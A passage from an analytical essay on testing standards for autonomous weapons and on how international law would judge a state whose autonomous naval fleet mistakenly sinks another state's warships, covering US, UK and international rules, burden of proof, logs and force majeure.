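- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jammers.

State A's underwater fleet fits none of these exemptions, because nobody supervises it and it fires missiles at crewed ships. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which Breaking Defense covered when the Pentagon issued the 2023 text, is more troubling. The directive relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary to define "materiel". If officials decided that a crewed warship was materiel, a supervised patrol vessel that could kill a crew to protect itself might need no senior review, although the legal basis for such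 a killing would be weak.

Neither these exemptions nor the waiver clause removes the duty to test. The clause lets the deputy secretary of defence set aside the senior review, which requires three officials to sign off, in cases of urgent military need. A state operating under the directive therefore could not cite an emergency to justify skipping operational tests.

The directive does not cover some systems, including mines and autonomous cyber capabilities. An automated cyber counter-attack could therefore be exempt even if its effects amounted to a use of force.

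Software that commands other weapons is a less obvious gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive defines autonomy by what a system does, yet people still apply the term mainly to drones and munitions. Suppose State A kept ordinary missiles on shore and let a central program choose their targets. The program could start a war even though the missiles themselves would not be autonomous. CSIS would extend the definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets without a person. The existing wording arguably covers such a program, but a clear rule would prevent officials from testing the missiles carefully and the program hardly at all.

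Outsiders cannot tell how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the newer process, the Pentagon would not discuss any particular weapon. Secret reviews may still be thorough, but other states cannot copy them without knowing how they are done. The written procedure is therefore much better evidence of what the Pentagon considers feasible than of what it does.

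### The push for speed in Washington

The 2023 terms of Directive 3000.09 may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that.

The memorandum also makes the official case for speed, blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors deployed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. If an enemy's weapons improve every few months, a test programme that takes years may leave soldiers with obsolete defences. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

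Trump's memorandum still requires the Pentagon to carry out rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and asks officials for standard methods within 120 days. It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, though only if Congress provides the money. The range could address one of the shortages that the National Academies found in 2023.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 is a more direct threat to test requirements. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding, and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the board may be able to waive its testing rules even though the directive's own waiver clause does not cover them. The board cannot waive the federal law that requires operational testing of major weapons programmes before full-rate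 production. Testing requirements for smaller programmes, including many drones, are less protected from waivers.

Hegseth had already reduced the number of people who could check test results. In May 2025 he ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He cited redundant work and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

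Under the 2023 directive, that office sets standards for operational testing, approves test plans for major programmes and decides how much retesting a changed system needs. The cuts do not alter those duties, but they leave fewer independent experts to carry them out. Programme staff can still run good tests, but there may be nobody outside the programme with time to notice that the traffic was unrealistic or that a successful trial followed four failures.

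The counter-drone memos show how incentives can change without a change in the rules. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 28 September memo directing reviewers to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. Under a corrected version issued on 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

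Delay is a risk when drones are flying over military bases. Some of the reforms also look harmless to safety, or even good for it. The task force will keep a shared store of hazard assessments, which could save each base from repeating the same work. The memo would cut one kind of cybersecurity approval from months to days or weeks for systems that engineers have already tested and validated. Under the corrected memo, legal reviews still go to the Pentagon's general counsel, but through a different adviser.

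But a register that records only the risk of waiting is misleading. Suppose a month of further testing leaves a base with a 2% chance of a drone attack that would cost $10 million, an expected loss of $200,000. Skipping the tests creates a 0.5% chance that the new weapon brings down a light aircraft at a cost of $100 million, an expected loss of $500,000. A fair register would record both risks, but this one would list only the risk of further testing.

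The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to fix a purchasing system that has not kept pace with technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

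Vincent lists milestones for guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but none for testing. The 2023 directive gives most development and testing duties to the military departments, defence agencies and Special Operations Command. Its duties for other combatant commanders mainly concern how they use the weapons. If the new command is to develop or buy autonomous weapons itself, a revised directive should name it among the bodies that must test them.

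Critics worry about the combined effect of these changes. In DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego warns that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a poorly tested weapon. Gallego's office also objected to compressed testing timelines, and Gallego (2026) asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm during development, testing and fielding.

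The CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy* makes an independent case for speed, arguing that indefinite caution has consequences of its own because Russia is learning from each use of its systems in Ukraine. It recommends experimenting now in American exercises and systematically evaluating where the systems fail. This is a good reason to start tests sooner, but it doesn't justify fielding untested weapons.

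Congress may put some of the safeguards into law. Liang reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would make the existing review a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. It would also require records of how systems select targets and a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the Pentagon would have to share details of its safety testing with Congress. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and as of summer 2026 it was unclear whether the Senate text would become law.

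### Rules in other countries

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, including systems unrelated to weapons, from planning to retirement. Project teams have to assess ethical and safety risks, manage the quality of their data, test the system and monitor it in service. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, and the greater the risk, the more senior the person who has to accept it.

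JSP 936 applies to suppliers mainly through contracts. The ministry remains responsible for the AI it buys, so its teams need evidence from the supplier about the system's data, design, tests and known limits.

Britain also considers a weapon unacceptable if it identifies, selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can come at different stages, so a person does not necessarily have to approve each launch. JSP 936 sets no general error rate for weapons.

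Australia described its nine stages of control in a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. They run from legal foundations and design through testing, legal review and certification to limits for a particular mission and an evaluation afterwards. Even after reviewers have approved a weapon for general use, commanders must therefore decide whether it suits the mission. That would help State A avoid sending a fleet tested in open water into a crowded strait. However, the paper gives little detail on how much evidence each stage needs.

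The states with the most recent experience of AI in combat have published much less about their testing. China told the Geneva group in 2022 that states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as lethal weapons that have no human involvement throughout their operation, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve by learning beyond what people expect. A weapon apparently needs all five features to qualify, so the prohibition would not cover a fleet that can be recalled or whose model does not keep learning. China has not published a testing directive comparable to the American one.

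Russia told the same group in 2023 that its armed forces had adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. It accepts that people should control such weapons but wants each state to decide how, and it regards existing law as sufficient. Its public statements do not detail test standards. CSIS considers Russia, with its V2U, the closest to having a drone that can carry out a whole mission autonomously, and describes the drone's developers as free of Western ethical and regulatory limits. In the same paper, CSIS says both that nobody has fielded such complete autonomy and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, so it is unclear how far Russia has gone.

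Israel has said its military lawyers review new weapons, but it publishes few details of how it tests AI. Ukraine's official rules are also hard to find. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces routinely use automatic target recognition and navigation aids, and their Delta software combines reports from drones, satellites and civilians. These systems grew out of the needs of front-line units. Constant use in battle gives developers valuable feedback, but it cannot replace tests of whether a system would avoid attacking a neutral ship in peacetime.

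### What a weapons review has to establish

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, including Australia, Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. When one of them studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel are not parties. The United States reviews weapons under the Pentagon's own policy, which requires two legal reviews for any weapon that goes through the senior review process.

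Far fewer states are known to carry out reviews than have promised to. Researchers have usually found around 20 or fewer with an established procedure, including Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. Others may conduct reviews in secret, since Article 36 does not require states to publish their findings.

A review of a rifle mostly concerns the object and its normal use, because the soldier will decide whom to shoot. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders argue that because an autonomous weapon takes over some of the soldier's decisions, the reviewer also has to find out whether it can make them lawfully. They would start the review early enough to influence the design and return to it over the weapon's life.

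State A's reviewer would need to see the operating envelope, where the training data came from, and test results for each set of conditions. They would also need to know the firing threshold, who chose it and why, and what the fleet does when its sensors disagree. A lawyer cannot judge all of this alone, so testers have to explain how much the results can prove.

It is less clear whether the reviewer must consider the law on the resort to force. Article 36 refers to the protocol and to "any other rule of international law" that applies to the state. Reviewers have normally concentrated on humanitarian law, because ordinary missiles play no part in the decision to start a war. State A's fleet in effect makes that decision, so its compliance with the UN Charter depends partly on its design. Article 36's broad wording can support a review of that compliance, though there is little sign that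 states read it this way.

Directive 3000.09 is similarly broad. Its legal reviews must address all applicable domestic and international law, "in particular, the law of war". An American reviewer could therefore ask whether a fleet would fire in the absence of an armed attack, but the directive does not specify a test for this.

Test results do not apply to a model that keeps learning, so the reviewer should approve only a frozen version. Approving future learning in general terms would leave the important decisions to a process nobody had examined.

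After an update, a lawyer should see any change in when the fleet would fire, even if it affects only a few test scenarios. If State A lets vehicles fire on a prediction when they previously had to detect a launch first, the reviewer should start the review again, because the legal basis for firing has changed.

### Which international texts are binding?

The UN Charter binds all the states discussed here, and Additional Protocol I binds its parties. Directive 3000.09 and JSP 936 bind officials within their own governments, but a foreign state cannot sue over a breach of either. The international texts specifically for military AI are mostly political commitments.

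The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states have endorsed it. It says that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses, and that states should test its safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, states should check that critical safety features have not degraded. The declaration also calls for legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, auditable data sources and a way to deactivate systems that behave unexpectedly. Much of this resembles the American directive, so the two are not entirely independent evidence of what states think.

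In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. It affirms that international law, expressly including the UN Charter, applies to military AI at every stage, from design and testing to use. This supports examining State A's development work as well as the launch. Resolutions of this kind do not create binding duties by themselves, and this one sets no standard for how much testing is enough.

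The Geneva group of governmental experts works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 11 guiding principles of 2019 call for states developing new autonomous weapons to conduct legal reviews, consider hacking and data spoofing, and make risk assessment part of design and testing. The group's July 2026 draft goes further on reliability by including testing in realistic and variable environments. Drafts from the preceding years contain limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and measures to reduce unwanted bias in AI. These provisions address part of the problem with training data, but they don't require a state to show that its data cover every condition in which a weapon may fire.

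On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Governments have so far committed only to negotiate, so State A could not yet breach any resulting rule. Since the talks concern humanitarian law, a successful text might still not cover a machine that starts a conflict.

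### How much do the rules agree?

The table compares the main precautions with the most detailed public texts. "Geneva texts" means the 2019 principles and the later drafts. An entry such as "not express" means the text has no specific requirement, though a general duty might cover the point.

| Precaution | United States, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | United Kingdom, JSP 936 | Political Declaration | Geneva texts |
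|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, suitable training data | Auditable data sources; no measure of coverage | Data quality managed by project teams | Auditable data sources; less unintended bias | Less unwanted bias |
| Realistic testing | Developmental and operational, against adaptive enemies | Testing suited to the intended use | Rigorous testing within defined uses | Realistic and variable environments |
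| Maximum error rate | None | None | None | None |
| Limits on where, when and at what the system fires | Time and area consistent with the commander's intentions | Defined use and human involvement | Well-defined uses; ability to deactivate | Limits on targets, duration, area and scale |
| Protection against sabotage | Cyber testing and anti-tamper mechanisms | Security throughout the system's life | Security testing | Attention to hacking and spoofing |
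| Trials against other states' machines | Not express; tests must cover emergent behaviour | Not express | Not express | Not express |
| Checks after changes | Retesting, and a new senior review if the change is substantial | Monitoring and reassessment | Checks on systems that keep learning | Duties throughout the weapon's life |
| Legal review | Before development and before fielding for weapons under senior review | Required, also under Article 36 | Required | Required |
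| Specific check against firing without an armed attack | Not express | Not express | Not express | Not express |

There is broad agreement on realistic testing, security, legal review and renewed checks when a system changes. A state that fielded an armed fleet with none of these could not plausibly claim to have followed common practice. There is much less agreement on training data. None of the texts gives a maximum error rate, expressly requires trials against foreign machines, or specifies a test for the law on the resort to force.

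Even the agreement on testing is limited evidence of custom. Two of the columns come from close allies, the United States wrote the first version of the declaration, and the Geneva drafts are compromises that governments have not adopted. China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine have published too little to fill a column. State A cannot cite their unpublished practice to show that its own testing was normal, though their secrecy should not count as proof that they take no precautions.

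Even if most states fielded such systems after only basic tests, that practice would not settle which precautions are reasonable. It would be relevant, because a precaution that nobody has managed to take may be impracticable. In the American case of *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided with working radios. The court found the tugs unseaworthy even though few tug operators supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

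That was a domestic case about private companies, and an international tribunal has less authority to impose a standard that states have not accepted. But the reasoning fits a standard based on what a reasonable state would do rather than what states usually do. It applies best to precautions that are cheap and available, as radios were. These include simulating an encounter with a foreign navy's vehicles, but not statistically proving a one-in-a-million error rate in a future crisis.

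The reasons for lax practice also matter. If governments dropped a test because experiments had shown that it found no faults, that would be good evidence that a reasonable state could do without it. But the Pentagon has justified its recent changes mainly by the need for speed and the cost of duplicated work. A tribunal may accept those reasons for an interceptor that a base needs next week, but it would give them little weight for a peacetime fleet that State A could have kept in port until the tests were finished.

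## How would a state's care be judged after an error?

Suppose State B takes the sinking of its two warships to an international tribunal. Zigane points out in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that using AI does not change the conditions for state responsibility. State A's navy deployed the vehicles, so the dispute would mostly be about whether the sinking broke a rule.

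State A's records make no difference under two of the rival rules, because regardless of how careful it was, it loses under strict liability and wins if a breach requires hostile intent. Under Deeks's standard, the records could decide the case, because they are State A's main evidence that its precautions were reasonable.

Humanitarian law would probably not give State B a separate claim, because warships are military targets. Deeks thinks State A complied with that law if it reasonably believed that the fleet would attack only military targets in self-defence. To show that it reasonably believed this, State A would again need records of its testing and weapons review.

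### Two records of the same accident

Imagine two versions of State A that suffer exactly the same accident. One can produce only a certificate that the fleet passed the military's standard tests. The other has a full file, which contains:

- the source and date of every training recording, with a list of conditions the recordings do not cover
- the results of three operational trials, of which the fleet failed two
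- an operating envelope that confines the fleet to one strait, in visibility of at least two kilometres, for 12 months
- a signed decision to deploy, with the estimated error rate, the reasons for accepting it and the objections that officials considered.

With only the certificate, the tribunal cannot tell whether a warship ever sailed past the fleet in a trial, or whether officials knew of any faults. State A would almost certainly fail to show that its mistake was reasonable.

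The full file gives State A a chance of success, but some of its contents could also defeat the defence:

| What the full file shows | Effect on State A's case |
|---|---|
| Similar warships sailed past in hundreds of trials, and the fleet never fired | Helps, because officials had reason to expect the same at sea |
| Engineers found the cause of both failures, corrected it and repeated every test | Helps, because State A acted on what it learned |
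| Engineers never found the cause, but the third trial went well | Points to recklessness, because officials knew the fault might remain |
| State B's ships crossed in fog, and nobody had tested whether the software would block a launch in fog | Points to negligence, because State A relied on a limit it had not checked |
| Officials decided against having an officer approve launches because missiles can arrive within a minute, but approaching warships are usually in view for an hour | Weakens the decision to deploy, because the reason does not apply to ships |

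Buchan's approach depends on what a state could foresee, so the full file might even count against State A. A written estimate of the error rate is good evidence that State A foresaw a wrongful attack.

State A has a more basic problem in Deeks's scenario, because it let the vehicles fire on a prediction that an attack was imminent. Hardly any relevant data exist for training or testing such predictions. Even with the full file, State A therefore probably couldn't show that officials had good reason to trust the predictions, especially in peacetime. The outcome might be different if the vehicles could fire only after detecting a launch, and they mistook a missile from a third country's submarine directly beneath State B's ships for one fired by those ships. A competent officer with the same sensor data might have made the same mistake.

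Deeks thinks State A would be unlikely to meet the higher "abundance of caution" standard, since robust testing and very high confidence in the system should have prevented the error. A tribunal should be careful with this reasoning, because it infers poor testing from the accident. Suppose that on the day of deployment, a neutral expert who had read the full file would have been 90% sure that the fleet would wrongly attack only one harmless ship in a million, and would have seen a 10% chance that the true rate was one in 10,000. With 5,000 passages a year, the chance of a wrongful attack in the first year is about 0.5% at the lower rate and 39% at the higher one. If a wrongful attack happens that year, the expert should then be only about 10% sure of the lower rate.

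The sinking is therefore strong evidence that the fleet was unreliable, but much weaker evidence that State A was careless, because officials may have had good grounds for being 90% sure beforehand that the fleet was reliable.

### Who has to prove what?

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be.

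State B would have to prove that State A's missiles sank its ships. Deeks would then require State A to show that its mistake was honest and reasonable. This is consistent with the burden the ICJ placed on the United States in *Oil Platforms*, and it seems fair because State A holds nearly all the evidence. State B should have to prove any allegation that State A sank the ships on purpose.

International law has no uniform standard of proof. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and held that this was not enough. Suppose the judges in State A's case think it 70% likely that its precautions were reasonable. State A wins if it must show only that this is more likely than not, but loses if its evidence must be conclusive. Requiring conclusive evidence would come close to strict liability, since no state can prove that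 its tests left nothing out.

The burden of proof also affects what records states keep. A full file might contain a tester's warning that nobody answered, so a cynical government might prefer to keep only a certificate. Placing the burden on State A removes most of the advantage of keeping few records, because a state without records will usually lose.

### Logs and military secrets

State A also has to explain what happened on the day, so each vehicle should save its sensor recordings, the score it gave each ship, its software version and the orders it received. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) describes how such logs could turn a weapon into a "glass box", which lets investigators see what it did and on what basis. It also quotes a British statement calling for an auditable trail of who decided to field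 a system and how they assessed its suitability.

A log may record that a ship scored 0.97 but not why. Bo and colleagues warn that this opacity could keep investigators from learning how a weapon reached its decision. If State A froze the model, investigators can partly reconstruct how it did by replaying the recording through an identical copy. They could remove one ship or filter out a sonar echo and see which change brings the score below the firing threshold. If the model kept learning at sea, they would first have to recover the exact version in use when the weapon fired.

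State A will be reluctant to share these records because they could show State B how far State A's sensors reach and how to deceive them. According to Bo and colleagues, outside investigators generally depend on what states choose to share, unless they act under a binding Security Council decision. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), which also concerned warships in coastal waters, Britain refused to show the ICJ certain military orders, citing naval secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusions from the refusal. Similar treatment would help State A little if it had the burden of proof, because its defence would fail for lack of evidence.

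Partial disclosure might be enough. State A could release the recording of the encounter, the ships' scores and its test results, but withhold the sensor designs. State B might suspect that State A wrote some of the documents after the accident, so State A could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of every document on the day it deploys the fleet. The fingerprints would not reveal the contents, but would later show whether State A had altered a document and how many it was withholding. They could not show whether the documents were truthful to begin with.

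Neutral experts could examine the remaining documents in private and answer agreed questions, such as how many trials failed and whether the software matched the approved version. In an early precedent, admirals from five countries investigated the Dogger Bank shooting of 1904. State A's own inquiry might be faster, but State B would have less reason to believe it. Bo and colleagues report criticism that some past investigations too often blamed regrettable accidents instead of systemic problems or misconduct.

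### Force majeure

State A might also argue that events beyond its control caused the sinking. Article 23 of the International Law Commission's articles excuses an otherwise wrongful act if it is due to force majeure, which is an irresistible force or unforeseen event that is beyond the state's control and makes compliance materially impossible.

Under the Commission's commentary, an event does not count as unforeseen if it was easily foreseeable, and a state is not excused merely because compliance became more difficult. Bad weather that forces a military aircraft into foreign airspace can qualify, but a state's own neglect does not, even if the harm was accidental. In 1906, a bullet from rifle practice on a French warship fatally wounded an officer aboard the USS *Chattanooga* as it entered a Chinese harbour. The United States agreed that the killing was an accident but argued that the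 French officers should have stopped firing when the ship came into range, and it obtained reparation.

Article 23 also excludes the plea if the situation is due to the state's own conduct or if the state assumed the risk. The Commission reads both exclusions fairly narrowly. The state's contribution must be substantial, so a decision made in good faith that looks wrong only in hindsight need not defeat the plea. Any assumption of risk must be "unequivocal" and directed towards the states that are owed the obligation.

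Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, argues that a force majeure plea should never succeed for such mistakes, because a state that chose to deploy a weapon cannot claim that its malfunction was beyond the state's control, and because past accidents, such as a 2007 malfunction that killed several South African soldiers, make new ones foreseeable. Albader concedes that a state may have a stronger case if an adversary hijacks its weapon and the state cannot regain control. But Albader thinks the plea would still fail, because the state assumed the risk of malfunctions and hacking when it deployed the weapon. Otherwise, states could always escape responsibility by describing an AI error as unavoidable.

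The argument about assumed risk is hard to reconcile with the Commission's commentary, because State A does not unequivocally promise State B that it will answer for every malfunction just by sending a fleet to sea. Albader points to the Space Liability Convention, which makes states absolutely liable for damage their space objects cause on the ground, but states accepted that risk expressly in that treaty. They could do the same for autonomous weapons, and Albader recommends that they make such a commitment clear.

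Force majeure would still rarely help State A over the two warships. State A cannot plead it if it tested the fleet carelessly, and may not need it if it tested the fleet well, because it can then argue reasonable mistake. Force majeure would matter more under strict liability, but even then it does not fit a false classification well. A 1980 draft of the article would also have excused a state that could not know its conduct was unlawful, but the Commission left those words out of the final version.

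State A has a stronger case if State B hacked the fleet after the tests. Deeks expects some lawyers to accept force majeure if State A had protected the system reasonably, and others to object that it should have foreseen a hack. The answer seems to depend on the method of attack. State A could hardly call a hack unforeseen if its own security team had warned of that weakness, but its plea might succeed if competent experts had no reason to expect the method. State A could also plead coercion, another ground in the articles. Deeks doubts this fits, because State B would have hijacked the system rather than pressured State A into acting.

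Article 26 is a further obstacle because it allows no excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart. The Commission includes the ban on aggression among these norms. An unintended malfunction probably would not count as aggression, but State B could argue that it did.

### Compensation without fault

State A may have to pay compensation even if the tribunal excuses it. Article 27(b) leaves open whether a state that relies on one of these excuses must compensate others for material loss. The Commission included this because a state might otherwise protect its own interests at an innocent state's expense. This reasoning fits State A, which benefited from the fleet while State B lost two ships and their crews. Citing Ronen, Deeks suggests that State A might owe compensation even for a reasonable error, but notes that this is open to debate.

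The legal basis for payment is uncertain. Article 27 applies to the excuses in the Commission's articles, which include lawful self-defence. If a reasonable mistake brings the sinking within self-defence, State B can use Article 27(b) to argue for payment. If the mistake means that State A never breached the Charter, it is less clear that the article applies.

Even where Article 27(b) applies, it sets no rule for who pays or how much, and the Commission expected the states involved to negotiate. Tribunals have disagreed about compensation in cases arising from Argentina's economic crisis. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the arbitrators thought they had to set it themselves if the parties could not agree. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), the arbitrators left investors to bear the losses they suffered during the emergency.

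States could avoid this uncertainty by agreeing in advance that a state will pay for the damage if its machine fires by mistake. The rule would also encourage care beyond the legal minimum. Suppose State A's fleet has a one in 200 chance each year of sinking two warships worth $1 billion each. Its expected bill is $10 million a year, so it has a financial reason to spend up to that amount each year to remove the danger, even if a tribunal would already consider its precautions reasonable.

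### What State A must do after the sinking

A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop the conduct, offer appropriate guarantees that it will not happen again, and make reparation, as Boutin notes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*. State A should disarm the fleet and contact State B without waiting for a ruling.

In the sabotage scenario, Deeks would have State A contact the victim immediately and possibly share forensic information. The same approach makes sense here. State A's first message should give the ships' positions so that rescuers can reach the survivors. It should also say that nobody ordered the attack and that State A is disarming the fleet. State A should not name a cause until it has evidence, because State B will trust it less if the explanation later changes.

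State A cannot report an attack it does not know about. If its vehicles make contact only every six hours, State B may learn of an attack from survivors first. The vehicles should therefore report every launch immediately, even though the signal may reveal where they are.

Deeks thinks a reasonable state would also deactivate the vehicles and retest them thoroughly. It should withdraw all of them, because they share software. Testers can begin by replaying the encounter with different ship speeds, courses and spacing to see how widely the fault extends. If engineers never find the cause, State A has no good basis for guaranteeing that the error will not recur, and should keep the fleet unarmed or have an officer approve every launch. A second sinking would be much harder to excuse, because State A would have known of the danger.

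### Would an agreed standard make escalation less likely?

Deeks hopes that if states roughly agree in advance on who is responsible for such errors, victim states will react more predictably and accidents will be less likely to grow into wars. For this to work, State B would have to conclude before retaliating that the sinking was an error. A tribunal may need years to decide whether State A's testing was reasonable, but State B's government may have only hours to decide how to respond. Its leaders would also have to care about the legal answer while the public was demanding revenge.

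State A's actions after the sinking may matter more than the standard of care. Once State B believes that State A has disarmed its fleet, force in self-defence is no longer necessary, regardless of how well State A tested it. Deeks makes a similar point about the sabotage scenario, where State C should consider a forcible response unnecessary if it believes State A's account.

An agreed standard could also make it easier for a state to disguise a deliberate attack as a reasonable malfunction. Inspections would make this harder. Suppose State B starts out thinking an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. It expects a truthful state to admit inspectors 80% of the time and a lying one 10% of the time. If State A admits them, State B should become about 89% sure that the sinking was an accident. If State A refuses, State B should be only about 18% sure, even if State A is just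 protecting military secrets. State A would therefore benefit from deciding what it could let inspectors see before it deploys the fleet.

The Dogger Bank incident suggests that a procedure can help even without an agreed standard of care. In 1904 the Russian fleet killed British fishermen, and many people in Britain wanted war. The two governments agreed to an international inquiry instead, and Russia later paid compensation. One case is limited evidence, and neither government had to explain a machine's decision. But states could agree now on how quickly to notify a victim, when to disarm a fleet of autonomous systems and who may inspect the logs, even while they disagree about strict liability.
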